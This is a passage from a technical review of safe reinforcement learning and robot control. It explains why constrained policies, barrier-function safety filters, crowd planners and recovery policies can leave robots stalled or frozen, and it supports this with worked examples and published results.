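Several researchers have tried to make the cost signal more informative, so that training can tell dangerous actions from merely clumsy ones. A *safety critic* is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately trained theirs to overestimate. The critic $Q_C$ minimises

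$$\alpha\bigl(\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[Q_C] - \mathbb E_{\pi}[Q_C]\bigr) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\bigl[(Q_C - \text{target})^2\bigr].$$

The last term fits the critic to observed failures. The first term lowers the critic's estimate for actions in the recorded data and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the bias against actions the robot has not yet tried.

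During training, the program draws an action from the policy and rejects it if its estimated risk exceeds a threshold. After 100 draws without an acceptable action, it takes the least risky one. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount, $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With a discount of 0.99, a permitted rate of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. If the previous rate was 5%, the threshold is negative, and no action can pass because a probability can't be negative. The robot then always takes the least risky action it has drawn, which may well be to stay where it is if it is in front of a step.

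On simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. So overestimating risk does not always cause a stall. But stricter limits slowed task learning, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues started every method on the walking task from a policy that could already stand. They also warn that the approach will fail on difficult tasks, such as those with an unstable robot, unless the designer adds further assumptions.

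Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the cost limit, which they say needs much tuning and usually permits some violations. Their method, RESPO, learns the probability $p(s)$ that even the safest policy would commit a violation from state $s$. Training then minimises

$$\bigl[-V(s) + \lambda V_C(s)\bigr]\,(1-p(s)) + V_C(s)\,p(s),$$

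where $V$ and $V_C$ are the expected reward and cost from that state. Where the robot can avoid violations, it pursues reward under a requirement of zero cost. Where it cannot, it ignores reward and keeps the damage small until it is back in a safe region. The factor $1-p(s)$ also applies to the multiplier's update, so violations that no policy could have prevented do not raise the price.

That factor matters because the average cost is never below zero, so a plain multiplier with a limit of zero can never fall. When Ganai and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with this limit on four tasks, it earned almost no reward. RESPO generally earned the most among the constrained methods at low cost, and where another method earned more, that method committed several times as many violations. But when the estimate of $p$ was learned too slowly, RESPO's multiplier could grow very large, and the policy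 became cautious and collected little reward.

Other methods use a network to set a separate penalty multiplier for each state, so that a scrape at the step need not raise the penalty across the whole room. One such method, Feasible Actor-Critic, predates RESPO. When Ganai and colleagues tested it with a cost limit of zero, it generally kept the cost low but earned less reward. The usual update also makes the network's multipliers oscillate widely. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a quadratic penalty, which takes effect before the multipliers have adjusted, and trains the network towards a fixed target at each update. This method outperformed the competing methods in both safety and return.

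### Sparse rewards, long tasks and subgoals

A better estimate of danger does not help a policy that has never reached its goal. The walking robot's reward is *sparse*, meaning that the robot earns it only on arrival. A *dense* reward also gives points for partial progress. If the robot earned 20 points for getting as far as the step, it could collect them without touching the step, and it would at least keep practising nearby. Dense rewards can also trap a policy. If the reward depends on straight-line distance to the goal and a wall blocks the way, the robot has to lose reward for a while to get round the wall.

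Long tasks add to the imbalance between cost and reward. With a discount of 0.99 per control step, a violation 50 steps ahead counts for 61% of its full value, while an arrival 500 steps ahead counts for 0.7%. The robot also has to take many correct actions in a row to arrive, while a single mistake can incur a cost.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) addresses this with ITES, a method that splits the task between two policies. An upper policy picks a *subgoal*, a nearby position on the way to the goal, every 10 or 20 control steps. A lower policy controls the motors and is rewarded for getting closer to the subgoal, so it receives feedback at every step even when the task gives a reward only at the end. With a subgoal every 20 steps, the upper policy makes 25 decisions in a 500-step trial. At a discount factor of 0.99 per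 decision, the reward for reaching the goal at the end of the trial keeps 78% of its value.

Both policies also train for safety. A *cost model*, which learns from the robot's past safe and unsafe states, estimates how likely a proposed subgoal is to be safe. The cost model alone did not work well, because the upper policy sometimes chose safe subgoals that the lower policy could not reach because they were behind an obstacle. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the cost from the current choice to the end of the trial, and a multiplier to keep that estimate below the limit. So ITES still uses a self-adjusting penalty, but applies it to the choice of subgoals.

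The lower policy might still cross a hazard on its way to a safe subgoal. To discourage this, training uses *imagined rollouts*, which are short runs of the lower policy inside a *world model*. The world model is a group of eight networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Each rollout lasts a random number of steps, fewer than the interval between subgoals, and the cost model is applied to its final state. This safety estimate becomes part of the lower policy's training objective. Adding up the costs of all the imagined states worked worse, because the training signal became unstable and the model's errors accumulated.

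The table shows results on two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 40, averaged over five training runs. In CarGoal1, a small car drives to a series of goals and incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a hazard zone. The other task uses a simpler robot and gives a reward only for reaching a goal. SafeDreamer plans inside a learned world model and also uses a multiplier. TD3-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to TD3, another standard learning algorithm. FOCOPS and CUP are constrained methods that approximate the cost constraint.

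| Method | CarGoal1 reward | CarGoal1 cost | Sparse task reward | Sparse task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 18.3 | 21.7 | 8.64 | 33.5 |
| FOCOPS | 15.2 | 31.7 | 7.64 | 22.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.3 | 21.7 | 6.85 | 32.6 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 8.21 | 53.7 | 0.07 | 64.7 |
| SafeDreamer | 6.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| CUP | 6.14 | 36.1 | 1.76 | 12.9 |

SafeDreamer best fits the pattern of excess caution, with zero cost in CarGoal1 but about a third of ITES's reward. Gorbov and colleagues attribute its failure on the sparse task to the world model's reward predictor, which had too few rewarded moments to learn from. They also describe TD3-Lagrangian's behaviour in CarGoal1 as conservative, but it was unsuccessful without being cautious, since its cost of 53.7 exceeded the limit.

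FOCOPS came within about one point of ITES at a lower cost, which weakens the claim that a policy without subgoals cannot learn the sparse task. However, ITES was far more consistent in CarGoal1, where its reward had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 10.76 for FOCOPS.

The clearest stalls occurred in a C-shaped maze, where a simulated ant has to walk around a wall and incurs a cost for every step too close to one. With a cost limit of 25, ITES reached the goal in 88% of trials at an average cost of 15.2. SafeDreamer, FOCOPS and CUP never reached it, and their costs were 13, 19.4 and 6.8. Gorbov and colleagues say these costs are low mainly because "the agent remains stationary". The reward is the straight-line distance to the goal, which doesn't account for the detour around the wall. This explains part of the failure, and the cost limit may not be the main cause.

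Two other controllers with subgoals, one with a plain multiplier and one with no safety training, reached the goal in the C-shaped maze about as often as ITES. The subgoals therefore ended the stall, while ITES's cost and world models reduced violations by 42%. ITES succeeded in only 35% of trials in a harder W-shaped maze and 42% in a task where a robot arm pushes an object. It also takes a lot of manual work, because the designer has to define what counts as a subgoal for each task and choose the weight on subgoal safety, which was 800 in the mazes and 10 in Safety Gym.

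### Reward and cost side by side

Benchmarks that report reward and cost separately make stalls easy to spot. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built one such benchmark, *HASARD*, from the video game Doom, with six tasks at three levels of difficulty. They designed the tasks so that a player can always avoid the costs. In Remedy Rush, for instance, the player collects health items and must leave the poisonous ones alone.

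Yu and colleagues used this benchmark to test SDLA, their new way of setting the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier in the standard method is zero when the cost is below the limit and as high as possible when it is above, so a small change in cost can switch the penalty fully on or off. SDLA replaces the jump with a gradual response. It also gives extra weight to the cost of high-reward trials, so the price can start to rise before the average cost reaches the limit. These are the results for Remedy Rush, where the limit is 5:

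| Player | Level 2 reward | Level 2 cost | Level 3 reward | Level 3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 61.94 | 62.22 | 53.16 | 68.27 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 28.75 | 5.72 | 8.02 | 9.74 |
| SDLA | 44.02 | 4.67 | 26.21 | 4.48 |
| Human | 34.72 | 1.22 | 36.91 | 4.22 |

With the fixed penalty, the policy was almost perfectly safe but did no useful work. The human results show that this trade-off was not necessary. At the easiest level, the same method earned a reward of 28.21 and slightly exceeded the cost limit. In a task about detonating barrels, its cost at the hardest level was almost four times the limit. Ray and colleagues described this problem, in which a penalty is too severe in one setting and too weak in another.

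SDLA was the only method to keep its average cost within the limit in all 18 combinations of task and level, and in each it had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. The other methods' results come from archived runs, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Still, at level 3 of Remedy Rush, SDLA had more than three times the reward of PPO-Lagrangian at less than half the cost, which suggests that a poorly adjusted penalty weight can reduce reward without making the policy any safer.

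Low reward and low cost do not always mean that a policy is too cautious. In the hardest version of a task about carrying weapons, SDLA earned a reward of 2.87 at a cost of 2.85, well under the cost limit of 50, while humans earned 9.00. But unconstrained PPO earned only 1.99, so safety training probably did not cause SDLA's low reward.

### Is a policy far below its limit simply safer?

Whether SafeDreamer's zero cost is better than a cost of 21.7 depends on what the designer meant the cost limit to express. Ray and colleagues write that safety requirements usually have a "saturation point", beyond which a further reduction in cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer", and that the cost limit marks that point. On this reading, SafeDreamer gave up nearly two-thirds of the available reward without becoming meaningfully safer.

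At an exact solution of the constrained problem, $\lambda(J_C - d) = 0$, so either the cost $J_C$ equals the limit $d$ or the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero. A policy whose cost is below the limit should therefore earn as much reward as one trained without a limit. If it earns much less than another policy that also meets the limit, as SafeDreamer did in CarGoal1, training has not solved the problem the designer set.

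But few of these limits mark a real saturation point. Ray and colleagues describe the limit as a setting that a person selects, and they used 25 throughout. Gorbov and colleagues used 40 for the same family of tasks. At a limit of 25, the ITES policy for the sparse task would fail and the FOCOPS policy would pass. Tomilin and colleagues chose their limits by experiment to make the tasks challenging. A limit that only sets a benchmark's difficulty cannot show that 21.7 steps in a hazard zone are harmless, so the argument in defense of SafeDreamer is reasonable.

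Expected cost is an average, so it also treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. An average of 20 could mean 20 steps in a hazard zone in every trial, or 1,000 steps in one trial out of 50 and none in the others. If each unit of cost were a collision with a person, no hospital would accept 20 per trial, and a robot that avoided collisions by doing less would be the better choice.

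This defence is much weaker in the C-shaped maze. SafeDreamer never reached the goal there, and its cost was only about 2 points below that of ITES, a small difference given standard deviations of 17 to 18. That is close to excess caution, in the sense that a policy could reach the goal more often with no more violations. CarGoal1 shows a real trade-off, because ITES earned more reward but also incurred more cost.

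A designer who wants a cost near zero can set a lower limit, but this can also reduce task performance. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies at different limits, with ten runs for each. With the standard multiplier update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the average return from 22.8 to 6.6 in a task where the robot drives to goals. The return stayed at about 42 in a task where it drives in circles. In a task where it presses buttons among moving obstacles, the return fell from 5.6 to 0.5, so the robot did almost nothing useful at the lower limit.

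## Why can a safety filter or a cautious planner bring a robot to a halt?

A policy that has learned the way to its goal can still stall if another layer, such as a *safety filter*, can override its commands. The filter sits between the task policy and the motors, checks each proposed action, and changes any action that would break a safety condition. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *When are safety filters safe?* that engineers can put the same kind of filter behind many different task policies because it handles safety separately from performance. This separation also means that the filter has no information about the goal.

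### How the filter chooses an action

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, the function $h$ from the first section, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining margin. Many times a second, the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

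where $x$ is the robot's state and $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the action that the task policy proposes. The answer is the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. For the machines in this literature, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the action, so the problem is a *quadratic program*, with a squared distance to minimise and a linear limit. Computers solve such programs very quickly.

The filter has a simple formula when there is only one barrier. For example, if a robot can change its velocity instantly, the action $u$ is the velocity itself. If the proposed velocity meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter subtracts just enough of the component pointing towards the obstacle to meet the condition, and leaves the sideways component alone.

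### A wall and a pillar

Suppose a point robot has its goal at (3, 0), with distances in metres, and its task policy always proposes a velocity equal to the goal minus the robot's position. With nothing in the way, the robot heads straight for the goal and slows down as it approaches. Now suppose a wall stands between the robot and the goal. The wall is one metre thick and 40 metres long, with its near face along the line $x = -1$ and its middle level with the goal.

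On the near side, $h$ is the gap to the wall, $-1 - x$. If $\alpha(h) = 5h$, the robot may approach the wall at no more than five times the gap per second. A robot that starts at (−4, 2) moves freely until it is one metre from the wall, where the filter begins to slow it. At a point (−1, $y$) on the wall, the task policy outputs the velocity (4, $-y$). The filter removes the first component, which points into the wall, and leaves (0, $-y$), so the robot slides along the wall towards (−1, 0). It is within 10 centimetres of that point three seconds after the start, and it never leaves.

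A robot that touches the wall one metre from its end also fails to get round it. It only needs to move one metre up, but its remaining velocity points towards the middle of the wall, so it slides 19 metres in the wrong direction.

Suppose a round pillar of radius 1, centred at (0, 0), replaces the wall. At (−1, 0) the proposed velocity is (4, 0), which points straight at the pillar's centre. The filter removes all of it, and the robot stops at the same place as before. But if the robot touches the pillar one centimetre to the side, the surface there is slightly tilted, so a little of the forward velocity points along it. The offset grows, and the robot comes free on the far side after about 1.9 seconds.

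The difference lies in how sharply the surface curves. Let $L$ be the distance from the stopping point to the goal and $\rho$ the radius of the surface's curve there. At a small sideways offset $y$, the forward velocity $L$ pushes the robot outwards along the tilted surface at speed $Ly/\rho$, while the task policy pulls it back towards the centre line at speed $y$. The offset therefore grows at the rate

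$$\frac{L}{\rho} - 1.$$

For the pillar, with $L = 4$ and $\rho = 1$, the rate is +3. For the flat wall, $\rho$ is infinite and the rate is −1, so any offset decays. A wall that bulges gently towards the robot with a radius of 10 metres has a rate of −0.6 and still traps the robot. A surface is a trap whenever it is flatter than a circle centred on the goal that passes through the stopping point.

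### Stopping points on the edge of the safe set

Control engineers call such a point an *undesired equilibrium*, a state other than the goal at which the filtered robot stops moving. The equilibrium is *stable* if the robot returns to it after a small disturbance, as at the wall. It is a *saddle point* if the robot approaches it from some directions but moves away from it in others, as at the pillar.

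Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a filter of this kind can create undesired equilibria only on the edge of the safe set. The task policy alone would stop only at the goal, so if the robot stops anywhere else, the filter must be changing the policy's action. The filter changes an action only as far as it must, so the safety condition holds with equality, $\dot h = -\alpha(h)$. A stationary robot in a fixed environment has $\dot h = 0$, so $\alpha(h) = 0$, which happens only where $h = 0$, on the edge of the safe set.

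They also prove that the equilibria do not depend on $\alpha$ or on which valid barrier function is used to describe the safe set. In the example, an engineer who made the filter less cautious by choosing a steeper $\alpha$ would see the robot drive faster towards the wall and stop at exactly the same point.

For motion in a plane around one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues show that there is one more saddle point than there are stable equilibria, provided that every equilibrium is one or the other. The pillar has one saddle point and no stable equilibrium to trap the robot. The long wall, if its ends are rounded, has a stable equilibrium in the middle, where robots get trapped, and a saddle point at each end. The saddle points separate the robots that slide inwards from those that get round the wall.

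The count can't be zero, because a known theorem rules out any safe, continuous controller that brings the robot to its goal from every starting point when a bounded obstacle is in the way. Some robots pass the pillar on the left and some on the right, and those that start exactly between the two groups never reach the goal. The pillar is therefore the best case. In the plane, the starting points that lead to a saddle point form a curve, and a robot with slightly noisy sensors is very unlikely to stay on it. Traps like the one at the wall matter much more in practice, because robots from a whole region end up in them.

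### Corners, rooms and unsuitable task policies

Real surroundings contain many obstacles, each with its own barrier. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) proves that an equilibrium where the edges of these barriers meet is always stable if the number of independent barriers at that point equals the number of state dimensions. The state of a point robot in a plane has two dimensions, so two barriers are enough.

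For example, two pillars of radius 1 metre, centred at (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), overlap and form a notch at (−0.6, 0). Each pillar alone would have only a saddle point, but together they trap every robot that touches them less than about 1.06 metres above or below the centre line. The robot slides into the notch, where each pillar blocks the way out past the other. To leave, it would first have to back away from the goal, and the task policy never outputs such a move.

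Reis and colleagues also cover a second design, which puts the task into the quadratic program. It uses a *control Lyapunov function* $V$, which measures how far the system is from its goal, and requires the controller to reduce $V$ at some minimum rate. Safety and progress can conflict, so the program keeps safety compulsory but lets the controller miss the progress target with a penalty. Work from 2021 had shown that this design can create stable equilibria on the edge of the safe set. For a simple class of machines, the new analysis reduces the stability test to a difference in curvature between the barriers and $V$, as in the comparison between the wall and the circle around the goal. According to Mestres and colleagues, designs of this type can also create undesired equilibria inside the safe set, away from any obstacle.

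A robot can get trapped even with no obstacle between it and its goal. In an example from Mestres and colleagues, the robot is in a round, empty room with a radius of about 3.2 metres, and the goal is at (0, 0). The task policy would reach the goal from anywhere if there were no walls, but it takes a curved route. At the point (3, 3) on the wall, it proposes the velocity (9, 3), which points straight out of the room. The filter removes all of this velocity, so the robot stays at the wall. The task policy is at fault, since one that drove straight to the goal would never press against the wall.

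Changing the task policy doesn't always help, however. Mestres and colleagues describe a hook-shaped obstacle and a machine for which every linear task policy leads to a stable trap at the same point, although a nonlinear one might avoid it. They also identify a case with no undesired equilibria, but it requires a safe set whose shape rarely matches a room with furniture in it. If the task policy steadily reduces some measure $V$ and the safe set consists of all states with $V$ below a fixed value, the policy never drives the machine out of the set, so the filter never has to act.

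A filtered robot can also fail without stopping. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional case in which the robot circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle. Choi and colleagues show that parts of the state that the barrier does not restrict can grow without limit under a filter, even though they would stay bounded without it. In both cases $h$ never falls below zero, so a monitor that only records safety violations would not detect either failure.

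### Adding a navigation layer

Reis and colleagues list several repairs that researchers have proposed. One transforms the map so that every awkward obstacle becomes a ball. Another rotates the function $V$ to remove the equilibria around a single convex obstacle. A third uses a neural network to predict how long the robot would spend in deadlock and adjusts the filter to shorten that time.

Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, compute the barrier function $h$ from a camera's map of the free space. The function is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive between the obstacles. It solves Poisson's equation, $\Delta h = f$, where $\Delta h$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $h$ in each direction and $f$ is a negative function that the engineers choose. The solution resembles a sheet of rubber pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up from below.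 Because the solution is smooth, it avoids the jerky motion that sharp ridges in an ordinary distance function can cause.

The engineers can also make $h$ rise more steeply beside some obstacles than beside others, which helped robots avoid deadlocks in a simulation. This is consistent with the proof that the choice of $h$ makes no difference, because each simulated robot had inertia and its filter kept it in a smaller safe set whose shape depends on $h$. For a robot that can change its velocity instantly, a different $h$ may change its route to an obstacle but does not move the equilibria.

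Bahati and colleagues tested the filter on a four-legged robot in a cluttered three-by-three-metre space, where the robot walked to the goal from all three starting points without a collision. Three runs are too few to show how often such a robot would get stuck. Bahati and colleagues describe deadlocks as a fundamental limitation of every safety filter that does not look ahead, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. They write that engineers usually deal with deadlocks by adding a navigational layer to the task policy, which keeps the robot away from regions where it would get trapped.

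At the long wall, such a layer would search a map for a route and give the task policy a series of intermediate goals. From the trap at (−1, 0), the first could be (−1.5, 21), just beyond the end of the wall, the second (1, 21), and the last the true goal at (3, 0). The robot would travel about 45 metres to reach a goal 4 metres away. For most of the way it moves along the wall or away from it, so the filter rarely needs to intervene. At the pillar, the layer can pick the left side and remember that choice. The theorem about continuous controllers doesn't rule this out, because it covers only controllers whose action depends on the current state alone.

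A navigation layer needs a map that stays correct long enough to be useful. If a door on the route closes, the layer can search for another route. In a crowd, openings change every second, so the layer has to predict where they will be.

### The freezing robot

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains why a planner that predicts people's movements may find no way through a crowd. Planners at the time usually predicted each person's path separately, then looked for a route that avoided all the predicted paths. Once a crowd was dense enough, they classified every route as unsafe, so the robot stopped or made needless evasive movements. Trautman calls this the *freezing robot problem* and notes that a usable path typically exists.

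In an invented example, a row of people walks towards a robot, with two metres between neighbours. The robot and a person touch when their centres are half a metre apart, and the planner adds a margin of two standard deviations of its prediction error. In the middle of a gap, the robot is one metre from the person on either side, so the planner treats the gap as open only if the standard deviation is at most 0.25 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres now and grows by 0.1 metres per second, every gap appears closed beyond 1.5 seconds, and a planner that looks further ahead than that finds no route.

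The obvious remedy is to predict people's movements more accurately. Some researchers built better models of how individuals walk. Others kept the predicted error fixed at the current measurement error, reasoning that the robot would replan a moment later anyway. When people are two metres apart, either approach can let the planner find gaps between them again.

But if the people are walking shoulder to shoulder, with 0.8 metres between their centres, the middle of a gap is only 0.4 metres from each neighbour, so the robot doesn't fit even if the planner knows everyone's path exactly. Trautman shows that planning fails in crowds like this even with perfect prediction of each individual. The robot has to go all the way round the group, although people would have let it through. It would fit if the two nearest people each moved 10 centimetres aside.

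The planner does not account for people reacting to the robot. Trautman therefore predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. The method first predicts each person's path separately with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole paths. It then gives a low probability to any combination in which two paths nearly meet. In the most probable combinations, everyone, including the robot, gives way a little, and the robot follows the path predicted for it. An extended version allows for several possible destinations per person.

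Trautman tested these planners in a university dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. At nearly one person per square metre, the extended version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version and twice as often as the basic one. A planner built on the *dynamic window approach*, a widely used method that picks the best velocity the robot can reach next, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

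These results suggest that freezing does not make a robot safer. In such a crowd, excess caution reduced both progress and safety. In one run, a robot trying to make way for people drove into a wall. Trautman argues that highly evasive paths can be dangerous as well as slow, and the higher rate of unsafe behaviour supports this.

The main objection is that people may not cooperate. A small child, a patient with a walking frame or someone looking at a phone may not step aside, and a robot that was counting on those 10 centimetres then ends up closer to them than a cautious one would. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, treat cooperation as something the robot's own behaviour can encourage, and their runs in a university dining hall support this for that setting. But diners at one university don't represent every crowd. Overhead cameras also tracked the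 people in these experiments, and a robot relying on its own sensors would see less.

### Optimism at a distance, caution close up

*Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two planners. The upper one, called the Probabilistic Gap Planner, plans eight seconds ahead and picks a direction where the crowd is likely to be thinner. The lower one plans two or three seconds ahead and avoids imminent collisions. The upper planner assumes that people will generally make way later on, and the lower one handles each actual encounter. Some lower planners also assume cooperation.

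The upper planner compares about twenty candidate routes. For each moment on each route, it estimates the probability of a collision with every person nearby and multiplies this by

$$\tau = \frac{\sigma_{0,\text{robot}}}{\sigma_{i,\text{robot}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{0,\text{person}}}{\sigma_{i,\text{person}}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty about a position now and $\sigma_i$ the uncertainty at the later time step $i$. With the settings in the paper, both uncertainties triple within about six seconds if the robot and the person move at one metre per second, so $\tau$ falls to one-ninth. The collision estimate already contains another factor that falls to one-ninth. A head-on meeting that the planner expects in six seconds therefore counts as a collision risk of about 1%, while the same meeting right now counts as certain.

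Growing uncertainty lowers the predicted risk here, because more time and space give both sides more chances to step aside, whereas in the freezing problem it closed the gaps in the row of people. The planner also never rejects a route outright. A high risk only reduces the value of the progress that follows it, so there is always a best route, even if all are poor.

Probst and colleagues added the upper planner to three existing lower planners and simulated more than 6,600 crossings of a square 10 metres wide, with up to one person per square metre. ORCA assumes that both sides share the work of avoiding each other, while the social force planner treats people as sources of a repelling force. The table gives averages over all crowd densities. The collision and closeness columns show the percentage of time steps in which each occurred, counting only steps when the robot was moving.

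| Lower planner | Upper planner added | Collision | Within 1 m of someone | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window | no | 0.25 | 13.2 | 12.2 m |
| Dynamic window | yes | 0.24 | 12.4 | 12.4 m |
| ORCA | no | 0.50 | 8.2 | 18.7 m |
| ORCA | yes | 0.44 | 6.8 | 19.0 m |
| Social force | no | 1.34 | 17.7 | 13.0 m |
| Social force | yes | 0.89 | 15.4 | 13.5 m |

The upper planner reduced collisions for all three planners, by a third for the social force planner and only slightly for the dynamic window planner. Paths became a little longer. The robot reached its goal somewhat sooner with the dynamic window planner and 0.3 seconds later with the social force planner, and the change in time with ORCA was not statistically significant.

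The dynamic window planner makes no assumption about cooperation, yet it had the lowest average collision rate of the three, and that rate rose only moderately in the densest crowds. Trautman had found a planner of this type inadequate in dense crowds. Probst and colleagues' version also predicts where people are heading, which may account for some of the difference. The simulated pedestrians follow a rule that makes them avoid others, so they may have given way more readily than the students in Trautman's study.

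The way collisions are counted also matters. Probst and colleagues leave out collisions that happen while the robot is standing, because they assume a standing robot is not responsible for avoiding them. They report no separate count of freezes. A planner that often stops in a crowd would take longer to arrive, but its collision rate would not include the people who walked into it while it was stopped.

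### When standing still is dangerous

Halting is not always safe under the barrier condition, because $\dot h$ can be negative for a stationary robot if something else moves. If $h$ is the distance to a person less a margin, and the person walks towards the robot at one metre per second, then $h$ falls by one metre per second while the robot stands still. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$ and $h = 0.3$ metres, the condition allows $h$ to fall by at most 0.6 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres per second or more. If there is a wall behind it, the quadratic program has no solution. A strong wind can have the same effect on a drone.

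Bahati and colleagues include this effect in their tests with moving obstacles. Their program compares each $h$ with the previous one to estimate how fast it is changing by itself. For both robots they tested, the safe response to an approaching obstacle was to move. While people rearranged a desk chair and a box around the four-legged robot, the filter moved it out of the way and $h$ stayed positive throughout. A humanoid robot with the same filter followed its velocity commands less accurately, and $h$ briefly fell below zero, although nothing touched the robot.

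Many designs still treat stopping as a safe last resort, including backup policies that simply brake. But stopping can be unsafe even at walking speed, as when the stopping rule of Malmir and colleagues increased collisions in a simulated crowd. On a road, speeds are higher and the people behind may not expect a stop.

Suppose a driverless car becomes unsure of the road ahead and stops in its lane just after a bend. In this example, with invented numbers, a driver behind it is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and first sees the car from 35 metres away. The driver travels 22.5 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time, then needs another 18.75 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. The total is more than 41 metres, so the driver hits the stopped car at about 31 kilometres per hour. If the driverless car had kept moving at 3 metres per second,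 the driver would have slowed to its speed with 5 metres to spare.

A barrier function $h$ that measures only the distance to obstacles ahead allows a car either to stop or to creep forward, provided the road in front is clear for long enough. To distinguish between the two, engineers would have to include the traffic behind in $h$. They would then need to predict how the following driver will react, and a very pessimistic prediction could leave the car with no allowed action. Some of the harm is also hard to express as a distance, such as when a car stops across a junction and holds up an ambulance without hitting anything.

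## How does handing control to a recovery policy work, and when does it trap the robot?

A safety filter corrects the task policy's commands one at a time. Another kind of layered controller hands control to a second policy until the danger has passed. The idea is older than learned control. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture* so that engineers could try out new control software on real machines. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller, which may contain mistakes, with a simpler one that the engineers trust. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover the machine.

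Engineers can calculate this region from equations for a simple machine, but usually not for a robot arm that works from camera images. Some designs simulate the backup policy to check that it would still work, and others learn the region's boundary from data. If the learned region is too small, the robot can get stuck.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, made all the parts learnable. Their method works like this:

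1. Before the robot starts its task, engineers collect examples of violations. For navigation tasks, they placed the robot in various spots and steered it at the nearest obstacle. The examples don't have to include any successful trials.
2. A safety critic and a recovery policy train on these examples.
3. The robot starts the task. At each step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
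4. If the risk is at or below a threshold, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise, it carries out an action from the recovery policy.
5. The critic and both policies continue to train on the new experience.

The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb E\bigl[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a violation and 0 otherwise, and the next action comes from the two policies working together. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8, a state one step before a certain violation has a risk of 0.8, and a state two steps before it has 0.64. A larger $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a value made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

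The recovery policy minimises only the estimated risk, and the task policy maximises only the task reward. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the actions the robot carried out. The task policy learns from the actions it *proposed*, which the program stores even when the robot did something else. The task policy can then learn that a risky proposal leads to a step backwards. In a test where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, the robot rarely completed the task without this relabelling.

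Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train one policy for both safety and reward, using fixed penalties, multipliers or a multiplier combined with a filter. The six simulated tasks were two obstacle courses, a maze perceived through either coordinates or a camera, and the block task with and without a moving obstacle. The score was the number of successes so far plus one, divided by the number of violations so far plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to guide its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target, it scored three times higher, over three runs.

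This score does not account for stalls. A robot that never moved would score 1, while one with 50 successes and 60 violations would score 0.84. The separate counts are more convincing, because Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, on every simulated task except the one with the moving obstacle. When violations happened, the recovery policy was usually already in control, so the critic had correctly detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation.

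### A doorway above the threshold

Suppose a robot must go down a corridor and through a doorway. With invented numbers, the critic estimates the risk of stepping into the first cell at 0.1, the second at 0.2, and the third, the doorway, at 0.35. The threshold is 0.3.

- In the first cell, the task policy proposes a step forward. The risk is 0.2, so the robot takes the step.
- In the second cell, the task policy again proposes a step forward. The risk is 0.35, so the recovery policy takes over and chooses the action with the lowest risk, a step back to the first cell.
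- In the first cell, the task policy proposes a step forward.

The robot repeats these two moves until time runs out. Both policies behave as trained, and the log shows a timeout with no violations.

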